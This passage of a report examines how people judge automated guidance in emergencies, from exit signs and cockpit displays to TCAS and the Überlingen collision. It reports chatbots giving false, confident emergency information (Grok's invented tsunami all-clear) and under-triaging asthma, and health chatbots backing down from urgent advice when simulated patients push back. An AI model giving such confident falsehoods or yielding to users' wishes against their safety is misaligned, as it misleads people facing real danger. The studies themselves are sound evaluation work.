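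| The warning passed its many automatic checks very quickly | The checks might not have been working properly | A clear, genuine launch might also have passed quickly |
| Ground radar showed no missiles | Radar could have confirmed the launch independently | Radar could not see missiles until they rose above the horizon |

The number of missiles was probably the best of these cues, if Petrov was right about how the United States would attack. The system was new, which was a reason to doubt all its warnings, but no more reason to doubt this one than any other. The radar became more informative as time passed, but waiting left less time to respond to a real attack.

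Petrov later said he was never certain and had put the odds of a real attack at about even. His decision is still defensible. Passing on a false warning might have helped start a nuclear war, so the system needed to be far more likely right than wrong before anyone acted on it. The decision to launch was also not his, and his superiors could still have received other evidence.

Drawing a general lesson from Petrov's correct judgment is risky. If the missiles had been real, an officer with the same doubts would have delayed a correct warning, and people would now cite the case as a failure of human judgment. To test whether such reasoning is reliable, researchers would need to know how often operators who reason this way dismiss true alarms as well as false ones. Petrov also knew a good deal about the system's weaknesses, whereas a driver near a wildfire usually knows nothing about how her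 app collects road closures.

### Signs that warn people off an exit

Designers can sometimes add a cue where the building has none. An ordinary exit sign stays lit after smoke has filled the staircase behind it, and people may not discover the smoke until they open the door.

In *Dissuasive Exit Signage for Building Fire Evacuation*, Olander, Nilsson and colleagues (2017) used a questionnaire to compare sign designs that tell people not to use an exit. The most effective designs clearly canceled the usual message, for instance with a red X across the whole exit sign. Flashing red lights made the warning seem more urgent. The answers show what people noticed and understood while looking at the designs, which is easier than spotting a sign while hurrying through a building.

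In one experiment by Galea's group at the University of Greenwich, only 38% of people in an unfamiliar building noticed a conventional exit sign straight ahead of them, although everyone who noticed it followed it. About three-quarters noticed a sign with moving lights. Most people could therefore miss a red X meant to stop them if it appears on a small, static sign.

If a faulty sensor makes a sign show a red X over the only clear staircase, people who obey the sign may have no way out. A window in the staircase door would let them check for smoke themselves, even if the sensor failed.

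### Keeping the evidence in view

The same principle applies to robots and phones. A robot should not stand in front of an exit sign or draw everyone's attention away from it, as the robot in the staged fire seems to have done. A navigation app should keep the map visible behind its instruction so that drivers can compare the map with the road ahead.

Guidance can also direct people's attention to the cue that matters. "Turn left on Mill Road. If you see flames or heavy smoke, go straight on to Highway 9" takes a few seconds to hear, and it tells the driver when to abandon the route and where to go instead. The cue has to distinguish a bad route from a good one. Faint haze would be a poor choice because it may hang over every road in the county. The cue must also appear early enough for people to act on it. Telling Grenfell's residents to leave if they saw fire would have helped those above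 the burning apartment much sooner than those on the south side, who needed a warning from somebody watching outside.

Fixed exit signs are worth keeping even where robots or changing signs do most of the guiding, because fixed signs do not get lost or lose their connection. Wagner notes that they cannot adapt to an emergency and are sometimes confusing, which is part of the case for robots. After the 1993 bombing, the Port Authority added glow-in-the-dark markings to the stairs of the World Trade Center, and survivors of the 2001 attacks named them among the things that had helped them most. "All you had to do was follow those yellow-green stripes," one survivor said. The markings were especially useful where a staircase broke off and people had to cross a floor of machinery with many doors.

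## Where AI advice fails in emergencies, and whether users can tell

A driver can check an app's directions against the road ahead, but someone who asks a chatbot whether a warning still applies, or whether chest tightness can wait until morning, has much less to check the answer against. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of American adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. It also cites a study of Microsoft's Copilot in which questions about people's own symptoms rose in the evening and at night, when doctors are harder to reach.

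Some chatbot errors are much easier to catch than others. A hiker who was told to carry too little water can see it running out. Someone near a beach can't see whether a tsunami warning has ended, but can check an official website in a minute. A patient whose chatbot plays down an asthma attack may be able to discover the mistake only by asking a doctor.

### Plans that fell apart on the mountain

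Around the start of September 2026, three 20-year-olds set out to climb Mount Shasta, a 14,179-foot volcano in northern California, with a plan they had made partly with Google's chatbot Gemini. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Hikers Rescued After Using Google AI to Plan Disastrous Trip* that the county sheriff's office blamed Gemini for advising them to take far less food and water than they needed. They reached the top at 7:30 p.m., strayed into the wrong canyon while descending in the dark, and spent the night there. Rescuers escorted them out the next day, one with an injured knee.

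The hikers could see that the plan was failing when they were still below the summit by late afternoon, and they could have turned back. But a shortage of food and water becomes obvious only when it is too late to pack more. Nick Meyers, who manages the Forest Service's climbing and avalanche center on the mountain, gave them credit for doing some research. "But I think they kind of turned their brains off," he told Peterson (2026) in *AI gets people into trouble in the backcountry*.

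Peterson collected other cases. One visitor to Mount Shasta pitched her tent near a "No Camping" sign and insisted that AI had told her she could. A man at a trailhead was carrying an AI-generated map with major landmarks on the wrong side of a neighboring peak. In British Columbia, rescuers used a helicopter to retrieve a 16-year-old from a ledge on Crown Mountain. He had planned his trip with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, but later said he had also used Google Maps and a popular hiking app, so it is unclear how much Claude contributed.

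People got all of this advice while planning, before any emergency. They had time to compare it with a guidebook or phone the ranger station, so these cases are weak evidence of how people treat a machine's instructions when they are already in danger.

We also can't learn from press reports how often such advice goes wrong, because nobody reports on the hikers who planned with a chatbot and returned safely. At Grand Teton National Park in Wyoming, the share of visitors who say they use AI for travel information rose from zero to 26% in about a year. If a quarter of hikers use AI, about a quarter of rescued hikers will have used it even if it has no effect on their safety. Rescue totals have not surged so far. Meyers's office averages a dozen rescues a year and expected an average 2026. Wyoming had recorded 312 search-and-rescue calls by late October, compared with 466 in all of 2025 and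 377 in all of 2024.

### A tsunami warning that was still in force

On July 29, 2025, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's east coast triggered tsunami warnings around the Pacific. Grok, the chatbot that replies to people who tag it on the social network X, told users that the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center had cancelled Hawaii's warning at 3:23 p.m. "after data showed no significant waves." In fact, the warning had been in effect for 40 minutes at that time and remained in effect for another seven hours.

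The account of Grok's error comes from The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information*, which reprints a report by SFGATE, a San Francisco news site. Big Island Video News (2025) gives officials' estimate of when the first waves would arrive, and the Hawaii Tourism Authority's *Tsunami Update #2* (2025) gives the time of the downgrade. The County of Kaua‘i published the times of its own all-clear and of the final cancellation.

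| Hawaii time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:43 p.m. | Authorities issue the tsunami warning |
| 3:23 p.m. | Time of the cancellation that Grok reported, which did not happen |
| 7:17 p.m. | Officials expect the first waves by now |
| 10:38 p.m. | The warning center downgrades the warning to an advisory |
| 11:15 p.m. | Kauai gives the all-clear for its evacuation zones |
| 9:00 a.m. next day | The warning center cancels the advisory |

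A false all-clear is about the worst thing a chatbot can tell someone on a threatened coast. Someone who believes it may go back to the beach, while someone who doubts a true one only spends a few extra hours on high ground. If the first mistake is 99 times as harmful as the second, the threshold from earlier in this report means people should ignore an all-clear unless they are more than 99% sure it is true. Few people should be that sure of anything a chatbot tells them about an event that began an hour ago.

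Users who doubted Grok could also have checked its answer easily, because the waves were almost four hours away and the official status was online. But the answer gave them little reason to doubt it. It named the right agency, gave an exact time and offered an explanation, which are the kinds of detail that make a real warning convincing. The one clue was Grok's statement that "no impacts occurred," which was true at 3:23 p.m. but meant nothing so long before the first waves were due. Only someone who knew the arrival time could have spotted that.

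Four minutes after the false claim, Grok correctly told another user that evacuations were under way and the warning was active. Two neighbors comparing their phones would have seen that the answers conflicted, but each person normally sees only one answer.

People reported similar errors in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that often appear above its search results. At least one critic had called up the summary by adding "+ai" to the search, so it is unclear how many people saw a wrong summary without asking for one. A Google spokesperson said that Search updates quickly as new information appears and that it had since begun showing a dedicated alert to people searching about the tsunami. X did not respond to SFGATE.

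The waves did no major damage, and there is no count of people who went home because of a chatbot. In the opinion article *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications*, Beaty (2025) proposes that platforms put official alerts at the top of relevant searches and feeds during a crisis. That would put the official information next to the error, where people could check one against the other. Beaty also wants authorities to announce the end of an emergency as deliberately as its beginning, so that people know what a genuine all-clear looks like.

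The Kauai Emergency Management Agency's *10:50 P.M., July 29, County of Kaua‘i, Tsunami Warning Downgraded* (2025) announced the downgrade but told evacuees not to return yet. For about half an hour, even a chatbot with current data could have accurately reported that the warning was over and still led people to return home too soon.

### When officials use chatbots too

Checking a chatbot against an official source works only if the official source did not get its information from a chatbot. In October 2026, Hurricane Isaias came ashore on the Gulf Coast, and a county emergency manager in Alabama published a graphic showing where a "sting jet" of high winds might strike. He had made it with an AI chatbot to draw attention to the risk in his county. A meteorologist noticed the error and phoned Laura Myers, who directs the University of Alabama's Center for Advanced Public Safety. "It did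 what he wanted it to do, but it was not meteorologically accurate," she told Bittle (2026), in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?*.

A resident had little chance of catching the error in that graphic. The graphic came from the county, where people should go to check what they read elsewhere, and the person who published it had evidently missed the error too.

Most emergency management agencies don't let staff use generative AI, but Myers and most other experts think many staff already use it. Emergency managers tend to write in jargon and leave out things they assume people know, and most American phone alerts are incomplete. A chatbot can turn jargon into plain language, point out that a draft has no deadline, and translate it. *Multilingual Agent System for Inclusive Wildfire Evacuation Guidance* (Kulkarni, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 80% of phone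 alerts and of state and county evacuation orders in the United States go out only in English, although about 26 million residents have limited English.

These benefits come mostly from help with wording. The Alabama graphic went wrong because the chatbot also supplied the meteorology. An official who already knows which streets to evacuate can check whether a chatbot's draft names them, but he usually can't judge a wind forecast or a translation into a language he doesn't speak. Those need to be checked by a second person who can.

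### An asthma attack that sounded manageable

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot that gives people health advice, including how soon to see a doctor. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing it within days (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as lab results. They ran each version 16 times, varying the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative had played the symptoms down, which produced 960 responses.

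ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency for each case: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three physicians had already set the right level for each case. In the clear-cut emergencies, 33 of 64 responses (52%) told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Advising less urgent care than the condition needs is called under-triage.

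Those 64 responses covered only two conditions: a worsening asthma attack in a man who had used his inhaler four times without relief, and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which acid builds up in the blood of someone short of insulin. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In an additional test with strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta, ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right. It seems to have recognized emergencies that are obvious from the start but had trouble with those that become dangerous as they develop.

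Earlier sections recommended giving people a reason for an instruction so that they can check it. ChatGPT Health gave reasons in the asthma case. Its answer mentioned that the patient's carbon dioxide was slightly raised, an early sign of poor breathing, but discounted this because he was "still speaking in full sentences." A doctor would see the warning sign and the flaw in the argument, but to most patients the explanation would just sound thorough.

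Testing ChatGPT Health on minor complaints wouldn't have revealed the problem and might have hidden it. For cases that people could safely watch at home, 65% of responses recommended more care than necessary, usually a scheduled doctor's visit. A user who had asked about a few sore throats would reasonably conclude that the system was, if anything, overcautious.

Its stated confidence did not help either. Confidence scores averaged 79% when the advice was right and 76% when it was wrong, and even that small gap seems to have come from some cases being harder than others, according to the journal's *Peer Review File*. Other chatbots have the same problem. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports 23 responses that under-triaged an emergency, all with a high confidence rating.

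Reassurance from friends or relatives affected the advice only in borderline cases, where two neighboring levels of urgency were both acceptable. In those cases, 13.3% of responses shifted to a different level with reassurance, compared with 3.3% without it. Slightly more than half of all shifts were toward less urgent care, and 30 of the 32 that followed reassurance stayed within what the physicians considered acceptable. The effect is worrying mainly because someone who writes "my wife says it's just heartburn" when describing symptoms probably doesn't expect the remark to change the advice.

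In one of the cases involving suicidal thoughts, a banner offering a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses when the patient described only his symptoms. It appeared in none when the message also included normal lab results, which have no bearing on the danger.

### The critics and the retest

The journal's reviewers raised several doubts about the headline figure. One pointed out that the emergencies covered only two conditions and that most of the 16 variations barely changed the advice, so ChatGPT Health hadn't really been given 960 different tests. Another thought that people in a true emergency were more likely to call 911 than to consult a chatbot. This objection is fair for a stroke, but less so for an asthma attack that somebody hopes will pass.

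OpenAI objected that the study did not represent how people use ChatGPT (OPB, *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, 2026). The company had also described the product as not intended for diagnosis or treatment (Healthcare Brew, 2026), but someone deciding at midnight whether to go to the hospital will use the advice despite that disclaimer.

The first objection is stronger. In the test, the chatbot had to answer with a letter from A to D and could not ask questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested six other leading models on the same 60 cases in several formats. They did not test ChatGPT Health itself. The table shows how many of 12 responses sent the patient to the emergency department. It gives two figures where the two AI judges that read the prose answers disagreed.

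| Emergency | Original prompt, answer by letter | Patient's own style, answer in prose | Patient's own style, answer by letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis with test results | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 | 3 or 6 | 12 |
| Asthma with test results | 12 | 7 or 8 | 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 | 0 | 2 |

Overall, the under-triage rate was 17% with the original prompt, 50% when the models answered a patient-style message in prose, and 21% when they answered the same message with a letter. Letting the chatbots answer in prose raised the rate, the opposite of what OpenAI's objection would suggest.

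The prose answers were better than their score, though. Every answer counted as a miss still recommended medical care within 48 hours, and many gave conditional plans. For ketoacidosis without test results, the typical advice was to check blood sugar and ketones immediately, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The judges had to score only the main recommendation.

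Advice of that kind can help patients notice an error they would otherwise miss. A man with asthma can notice if his chest tightens again within four hours, even though he has no way to tell whether a chatbot has misjudged his carbon dioxide level. He still has to stay awake, keep track and act if the tightness returns, and no one in these tests was actually ill.

Experts also disagree about whether the asthma answers were wrong. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay such a patient. The physician who reviewed answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not think the asthma patients had to go to the emergency department immediately. This is only one doctor's view, but it matters because asthma produced most of the original errors. Patients can hardly be expected to spot a wrong answer when doctors can disagree even with the lab results in front of them.

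### Other models, other emergencies

Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in July, published in November as *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*. They asked three chatbots 150 respiratory questions, 50 of which called for emergency care. Respiratory physicians graded the prose answers without knowing which chatbot had written them.

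| Chatbot | Emergencies under-triaged | Major safety errors, all questions | Consistent answer when asked again |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 8% (4 of 50) | 3.3% | 94.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16% (8 of 50) | 6.0% | 89.3% |
| Grok 4.1 | 22% (11 of 50) | 10.0% | 84.7% |

These rates are far below 52%, but they don't show that chatbots improved between January and July. The questions were different, they covered a much wider range of emergencies, and the chatbots didn't have to choose a lettered answer. With only 50 emergencies, ChatGPT-5.5's true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 19%.

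The last column suggests an easy way to check an answer, which is to ask the same question in a new conversation. If the answers differ, at least one is wrong, and the more urgent one is safer to follow because an unnecessary trip to the hospital is usually the smaller harm. But this check catches only errors that vary between conversations. A chatbot that misjudges a condition every time will repeat the error, and the patient will be more confident in the wrong answer.

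Smaller studies have been more favorable. Brown (2025), in *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, gave ten invented cases to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the online symptom checker of Britain's National Health Service. Both chatbots recognized all five emergencies, while the symptom checker missed one, recommending a call with a nurse for an acute form of glaucoma. In *The Potential of Large Language Models in Gynecologic Oncology Telephone Triage*, three models recognized every urgent case among cancer patients. A systematic review, *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, found under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2% and no reports of serious harm from the tools.

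*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, a study of six models, acknowledges that high scores on emergencies can be deceptive. Half of its cases needed immediate hospital care, so a program that sent everybody to the hospital would have caught every emergency and still scored 50% overall. Such a program would be useless because it would give the same advice whether or not the patient was in danger.

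### When patients do the typing

In all these tests, researchers wrote the messages. A trial by Bean and colleagues at Oxford had members of the public describe the symptoms instead. The chatbots gave accurate advice about how urgently to seek care when tested alone, but their accuracy dropped sharply when people used them, according to *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, a commentary from UCSF CODEX, a center for diagnostic excellence in San Francisco. People left out information or misread the replies. The chatbots sometimes gave too much weight to a single word or gave different answers for similar symptoms.

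The trial used older models, and OpenAI says it has since corrected some of the problems. Newer chatbots may be better at asking for missing information. But a better model may not stop people from misreading its answers, so the part of the gap caused by users may last longer than the part caused by the software.

In a longer conversation, a chatbot can ask questions, but a worried person can also talk it out of its advice. *SIM-UT* (2026) tested three health chatbots, in South Africa, Kenya and India, with simulated users who responded as patients there might when told to seek urgent care. The chatbots correctly identified emergencies but then backed down. Single-message tests can't detect this failure, and satisfaction scores might reward it, since people often like to hear that they needn't go to the hospital. The developers fixed the failures before releasing the updated safety features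 or expanding the services.

Users can at least see when a chatbot backs down. If it tells somebody to call an ambulance and drops that advice two messages later, the first answer is still on the screen. If they have learned nothing new about their condition in between, they have good reason to follow the first answer.

Another option is a narrower tool that asks set questions. *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models* (Bontrup, 2026) evaluated 16 models that give a probability for each level of urgency instead of a written reply. The best model could classify about half of users as having an emergency or not, at a 5% error margin, using a few details such as the main complaint and answers to questions about danger signs. The rest would have to answer more questions. It is useful that the model can identify which users it can't yet classify, although a 5% error margin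 may be too high if the errors are missed heart attacks.

### Wildfire guides under construction

BEACON, an app that Kulkarni and colleagues developed at the University of San Francisco, is close to what the driver near the wildfire needs. It combines weather data with fire boundaries and evacuation orders from Watch Duty, a nonprofit that tracks fires, and plots a route to a shelter that avoids the dangerous areas. A chatbot explains the route and answers questions such as "Should I leave?" in the language the user writes in. When the app can't find a safe route, it sends a notification and tells the user to call 911.

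The map shows the fire and the route together, so the driver can compare both with what she sees through the windscreen. In the team's tests, ordinary commercial routing services gave routes through areas the researchers had asked them to avoid, while BEACON's routes went around every active fire area. But BEACON can only avoid the fire areas in its data, so if the fire has jumped a road since the last update, the route may still go through the fire.

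Zhao, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *AI4Fire*, offer some support for building the app this way, with the chatbot passing on facts from other sources instead of working them out. They tested 35 AI models on wildfire tasks, though not on advice to the public. Six of the models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, ran every test in detail. These six correctly answered at most 16% of questions about past fires from memory, but at least 88% when they had access to the database.

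They did much worse at judging or predicting fires. Shown single camera images, they found smoke in only 51% to 64% of those that contained it. None predicted the next day's staffing on a fire better than repeating today's number would. Their stated probabilities of fire danger were less reliable than a forecast based on the calendar month alone, partly because the researchers had not told them how common fires were in the sample. A user who asks a chatbot where a fire is and where it will be tomorrow may get two equally fluent answers, but only the first deserves much trust.

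Kulkarni and colleagues report only their own observations of how BEACON behaved, using Colorado fires from the summer of 2025. They have not yet tested whether evacuees follow its routes or notice when one is wrong. Errors may be hardest to catch for the people BEACON could help most. An AI model translates the directions from English into languages the routing software doesn't support, and a driver who needs that translation can't easily check it against the county's English-only alert.

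## Giving orders or describing the situation

A designer who keeps the evidence in view must still decide how much of the decision to leave to the user. A command display gives an instruction, as in "Leave by stair B." A status display describes the situation, as in "Stair A is full of smoke," and lets the user decide what to do. Research on warnings favors clear instructions because people tend to leave later when they have to work out what to do. But research on automation has found that wrong instructions can do more harm than wrong descriptions.

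Wagner's five principles for evacuation robots contain the same conflict. A robot should do no harm, make itself understood by as many kinds of people as possible, act with authority, attract attention but keep interactions short, and, when necessary, evacuate as many people as quickly as it can. Wagner thinks a robot may demand that people leave, but that threatening them, or routinely lying or exaggerating to make them comply, is probably unethical.

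Wagner presents the principles as design goals that can be refined, not as experimental findings. The principles can conflict, since a robot with an outdated map does more harm the more authority it has. Wagner also thinks it is important for some robots to explain why people should leave, watch their reaction and rephrase the explanation, which would be hard in a short interaction.

### Wrong advice about ice

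Ice can stall an aircraft's wings or its tail, and the pilot's response is nearly opposite in the two cases, pushing the nose down for a wing stall and pulling it up for a tail stall. In 2001, Sarter and Schroeder used this problem to compare command and status displays. They divided 27 commercial pilots into three groups, and each pilot flew 20 simulated landing approaches. One group had no aid, one had a status display showing where the ice was, and one had a command display recommending a response.

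Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) give more detail in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*. The simulator moved and shook as an iced aircraft would. Eight approaches had ice on the wings, eight had ice on the tail and four had none. The displayed information was right 70% of the time.

Both displays helped pilots when they were accurate. When either display was wrong, pilots did worse than those with no aid, and the drop in performance was largest with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Pilots stalled 30% of the time without an aid, 18% of the time with an accurate one, and 89% of the time with an inaccurate one. Bragg and colleagues do not say whether these rates cover both displays or only one.

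At 70% accuracy, those rates average out to stalls about 39% of the time, so pilots would have been safer with no aid. The aid would have to be right about 83% of the time to be as safe as flying without it. The required accuracy could be higher, because pilots might trust a more accurate aid more and check it less, which would make its remaining errors more dangerous.

The status display also did harm because it showed a conclusion without the evidence for it. A pilot who wrongly believes that the ice is on the tail will choose the wrong maneuver even without being told to. Pilots also had little to check the display against. In a survey of 386 airline pilots that Bragg and colleagues describe, 93% said they detected ice mainly by looking for it, but pilots cannot always see the tail. Users can question a description much more easily if it concerns something they can see.

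Sarter and Schroeder suggest that status displays may be better for dangerous work unless designers can assume that the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues prefer a command display when pilots must respond immediately, as in a stall, even at some risk of a wrong action, and a status display when pilots have more time or a wrong action would have very severe consequences. Their advice doesn't cover the hardest cases, such as a stall close to the ground, where either delay or a wrong action could be fatal.

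### When explanations reduce checking

A designer can also combine the two forms by adding a description to a recommendation. Sadler, Battiste and colleagues tested this in *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, using an emergency landing planner developed at NASA. Twelve airline pilots played ground staff who had to find new airports for six aircraft at a time, under time pressure. For each aircraft, the planner recommended an airport and runway. In some rounds it gave only the recommendation, in others it added the chance of landing successfully on the first attempt, and in the rest it also gave reasons for that figure, such as the weather on the approach.

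Pilots who saw only the planner's recommendation checked the weather reports or approach charts behind it 62% to 65% of the time. When the planner also showed the chance of landing, with or without reasons, they checked 28% to 44% of the time. They checked slightly more often when the landing was risky (49%, versus 43% when it was not), but this difference could be due to chance.

The displayed risk had a clearer effect on whether pilots looked for another airport. They considered alternatives 37% or 38% of the time when the planner showed that a landing was fairly safe, 76% to 78% of the time when it showed that a landing was risky, and 74% of the time when it showed no figure. Sadler and colleagues think the pilots believed the planner's risk estimate but did not believe that it had found the best airport.

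Adding reasons to the figure made almost no difference to how much pilots checked or searched for alternatives, although they reported the most trust when they had the reasons. This is a problem for the idea that explanations help people catch errors. People may treat an explanation as a substitute for checking.

The experiment cannot show whether the drop in checking was dangerous, because the planner always recommended the option it rated best. Pilots who checked less might have missed more errors if it had recommended bad airports. But checking less also frees pilots to attend to other aircraft, which is useful if the planner's advice is nearly always good. Many pilots asked for the weather and charts to appear beside the recommendation instead of behind menus, which would make checking easier without requiring it.

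### Orders that pilots must obey

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system, usually called TCAS, that gives pilots both descriptions and orders. It exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and calculates how soon each will reach its closest point. Above 20,000 feet, it gives the first alert when another aircraft is 48 seconds from that point. Pilots hear "traffic, traffic" and see the other aircraft's position on a display. They should look for it but not maneuver yet, because the display is not precise enough to guide a maneuver and the other crew might move the same way.

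If the danger remains at 35 seconds, the system issues an order, called a resolution advisory. The computers on the two aircraft coordinate, so one crew hears "climb, climb" and the other hears "descend, descend." Each crew should be climbing or descending at 1,500 feet per minute within five seconds.

Suppose the two aircraft start at the same altitude. If both crews obey, one aircraft climbs 750 feet and the other descends 750 feet in the remaining 30 seconds, so they pass 1,500 feet apart. If one crew stays level, the aircraft still pass 750 feet apart. But if the crew ordered to climb descends instead, both aircraft lose the same height and the gap is zero, even though the other crew obeyed. If both crews ignored their orders and each picked a direction at random, they would pick the same one half the time.

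### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people and a Boeing cargo aircraft carrying two were flying at 36,000 feet toward the same point near Überlingen, Germany. A controller in Zurich was handling both aircraft alone while his colleague rested, and he was also moving to another screen to guide a late arrival. Maintenance work had disabled his direct phone lines and the visual conflict warning on his screen. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried eleven times to phone him. The times in the table come from the official German accident report, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

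| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews hear "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev's crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb, just as its pilot begins to descend, and orders the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS orders the Boeing to descend faster |
| 8 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster |
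| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people |

The Tupolev's crew noticed the conflict between the two orders. A copilot pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb, and the instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller did not know that TCAS had ordered a climb, because TCAS did not automatically send its advisories to the ground and he did not hear the Boeing's crew report theirs. He also said that the Boeing was to the Tupolev's right, when it was to the left.

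The Tupolev's crew had reason to follow the controller over TCAS. Their operations manual called visual checks and obedience to controllers the most important means of avoiding a collision, and described TCAS as an additional instrument. International procedures at the time left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority." There was a warning against maneuvering opposite to an advisory, but it was in a volume of mainly technical specifications. The Boeing's crew, however, had trained to follow TCAS immediately.

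It was not enough for only one crew to obey TCAS. When the Boeing's crew followed the order to descend faster, the height difference between the aircraft shrank. TCAS could reverse its orders during an encounter, but only under conditions that two aircraft descending together did not meet.

The BFU concluded that crews should be required to follow a resolution advisory without delay. It accepted that a pilot should in principle have the final say, but argued that the pilot has "no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give." This argument is persuasive for two airliners at night, because a pilot cannot tell from the other aircraft's lights which way its crew will turn, and discussing it with the controller uses up the time needed to escape.

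A similar failure had nearly caused a much larger disaster 17 months earlier. According to *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a study by the American aviation regulator, the FAA, a controller in Japan confused two flight numbers and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. Its crew kept descending after TCAS ordered a climb, while the crew of the other aircraft followed an order to descend. The 747's pilots dived abruptly to avoid a collision, seriously injuring nine people.

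### What changed after 2002

The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, strengthened its procedures from November 2003. Pilots must now follow a resolution advisory even if a controller tells them to do something else. They may depart from it if following it would endanger the aircraft, for instance by causing a stall or a collision with the ground, but they must not maneuver in the opposite direction. This limit makes sense because staying level halves the gap, while going the wrong way can eliminate it.

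Engineers also made the system more tolerant of pilots who disobey. A version published in 2008 can reverse its orders in more situations where two aircraft are climbing or descending together. It also replaced the order "adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "level off, level off," because pilots had sometimes misunderstood the old wording, which did not name the action, and moved the wrong way.

Disregarding a TCAS advisory is unsafe, and regulators have tried to make advisories safe to obey rather than safe to disregard. Early users complained of unnecessary alerts, and engineers spent years reducing them. According to the FAA, a representative of the pilots' union told a congressional hearing in 1992 that pilots should have "complete confidence" in a warning and treat it as mandatory. Crews also train for advisories before they encounter one in an emergency.

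An evacuation robot has few of these advantages. Nobody has comparable experience of its reliability in real fires, its users have usually had no training, and they may see smoke that its sensors have missed. Someone who takes a different staircase from the one it recommends may add to crowding there, but does not usually make the correct route deadly for everyone else.

The rule about conflicting orders does apply to buildings. If a loudspeaker, a robot and a fire warden can all direct people, the building's managers need to decide in advance which one has priority, and tell the occupants. They also need to share each source's instructions with the others.

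### Choosing between an order and a description

Suppose a correct order prevents one more unit of harm than a correct description, because people act sooner, but a wrong order causes more harm than a wrong description, by some larger amount. If the guidance is right 70% of the time, an order is the better choice only if that amount is less than about 2.3 units. If the guidance is right 99% of the time, the limit rises to 99 units. The guidance therefore doesn't have to be perfect for an order to make sense, but it has to be very reliable if a wrong action could kill.

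| | An order is better when | A description is better when |
|---|---|---|
| Time | People have only seconds to act | People have time to look and compare |
| Reliability | The guidance is almost always right in these conditions | It is often wrong, or nobody has measured how often |
| Knowledge | Users cannot see the danger or do not know the options | Users can see things that the system may have missed |
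| Skill | Users would not know what to do with a description | Users can turn a description into a plan |
| Coordination | Each person's safety depends on what others do | People can act differently without endangering each other |
| Harm | Acting late is at least as dangerous as acting wrongly | Acting wrongly is far more dangerous than acting late |

Most evacuations call for both orders and description. A hotel guest who does not know the building needs someone to tell her which staircase to take, but she may be the first to see that smoke has reached it. The order should include enough description for her to notice when it has become wrong.

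### Rewriting "Leave by stair B"

A bare order names only an action. A fuller version would read, "Leave now by stair B. Stair A is full of smoke. If you meet thick smoke in stair B, turn back and use stair C."

| Part | Words | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Action | "Leave now by stair B." | People can start moving before the message ends |
| Reason | "Stair A is full of smoke." | People know why they should avoid the other stair, and can sometimes check |
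| Sign of error | "If you meet thick smoke in stair B" | People know what would show that the order is wrong |
| Fallback | "turn back and use stair C." | People do not have to invent another route under stress |

The longer message takes perhaps eight seconds to say instead of two. The extra time matters little to people who may need several minutes to walk downstairs, and they can hear most of the message on the way to the stairs. A spoken announcement should also identify its source, which is a standard part of a warning.

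The sign of error needs careful wording. A faint smell of smoke would be as poor a sign as haze near a wildfire. Even thick smoke can fill the only way out, as it did in Stairwell A of the South Tower, so the fallback has to be better than continuing. The system should name stair C only if it has recent evidence that the stair is clear and that people can reach it. In some tall buildings, stairwell doors lock behind people, so they may be unable to turn back after the first flight. If there is no other staircase, the fallback might be to return to a room away from the smoke, close the door and call for help.

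When an emergency leaves only seconds to respond, the message should state just the action. Pilots can act on "climb, climb" because they learned the reason and the exceptions in training. Hotels cannot train every guest, but schools and offices can use drills to teach the signs of error and the fallback routes, then keep their announcements shorter.

Experiments support some parts of this message better than others. Sutton and colleagues found that alerts in a standard format worked better than typical ones, but they compared whole messages, so their results don't show how much putting the action first helped. In the virtual evacuation by Nayyar and colleagues, more people followed the robot when given a reason, but reasons did not lead pilots in the NASA study to check more.

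No participants in these experiments were told in advance what would show that an instruction was wrong, or given a second route to take if they saw it. The case for including both in the message therefore rests mainly on reasoning about what people need to change course. A useful test would send some volunteers toward a clear staircase and others toward a smoky one, with either the order alone or the full message. Researchers would need to count how many people continued into thick smoke and how many abandoned a safe staircase, and measure how long each group took to start moving.

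## How to signal uncertainty

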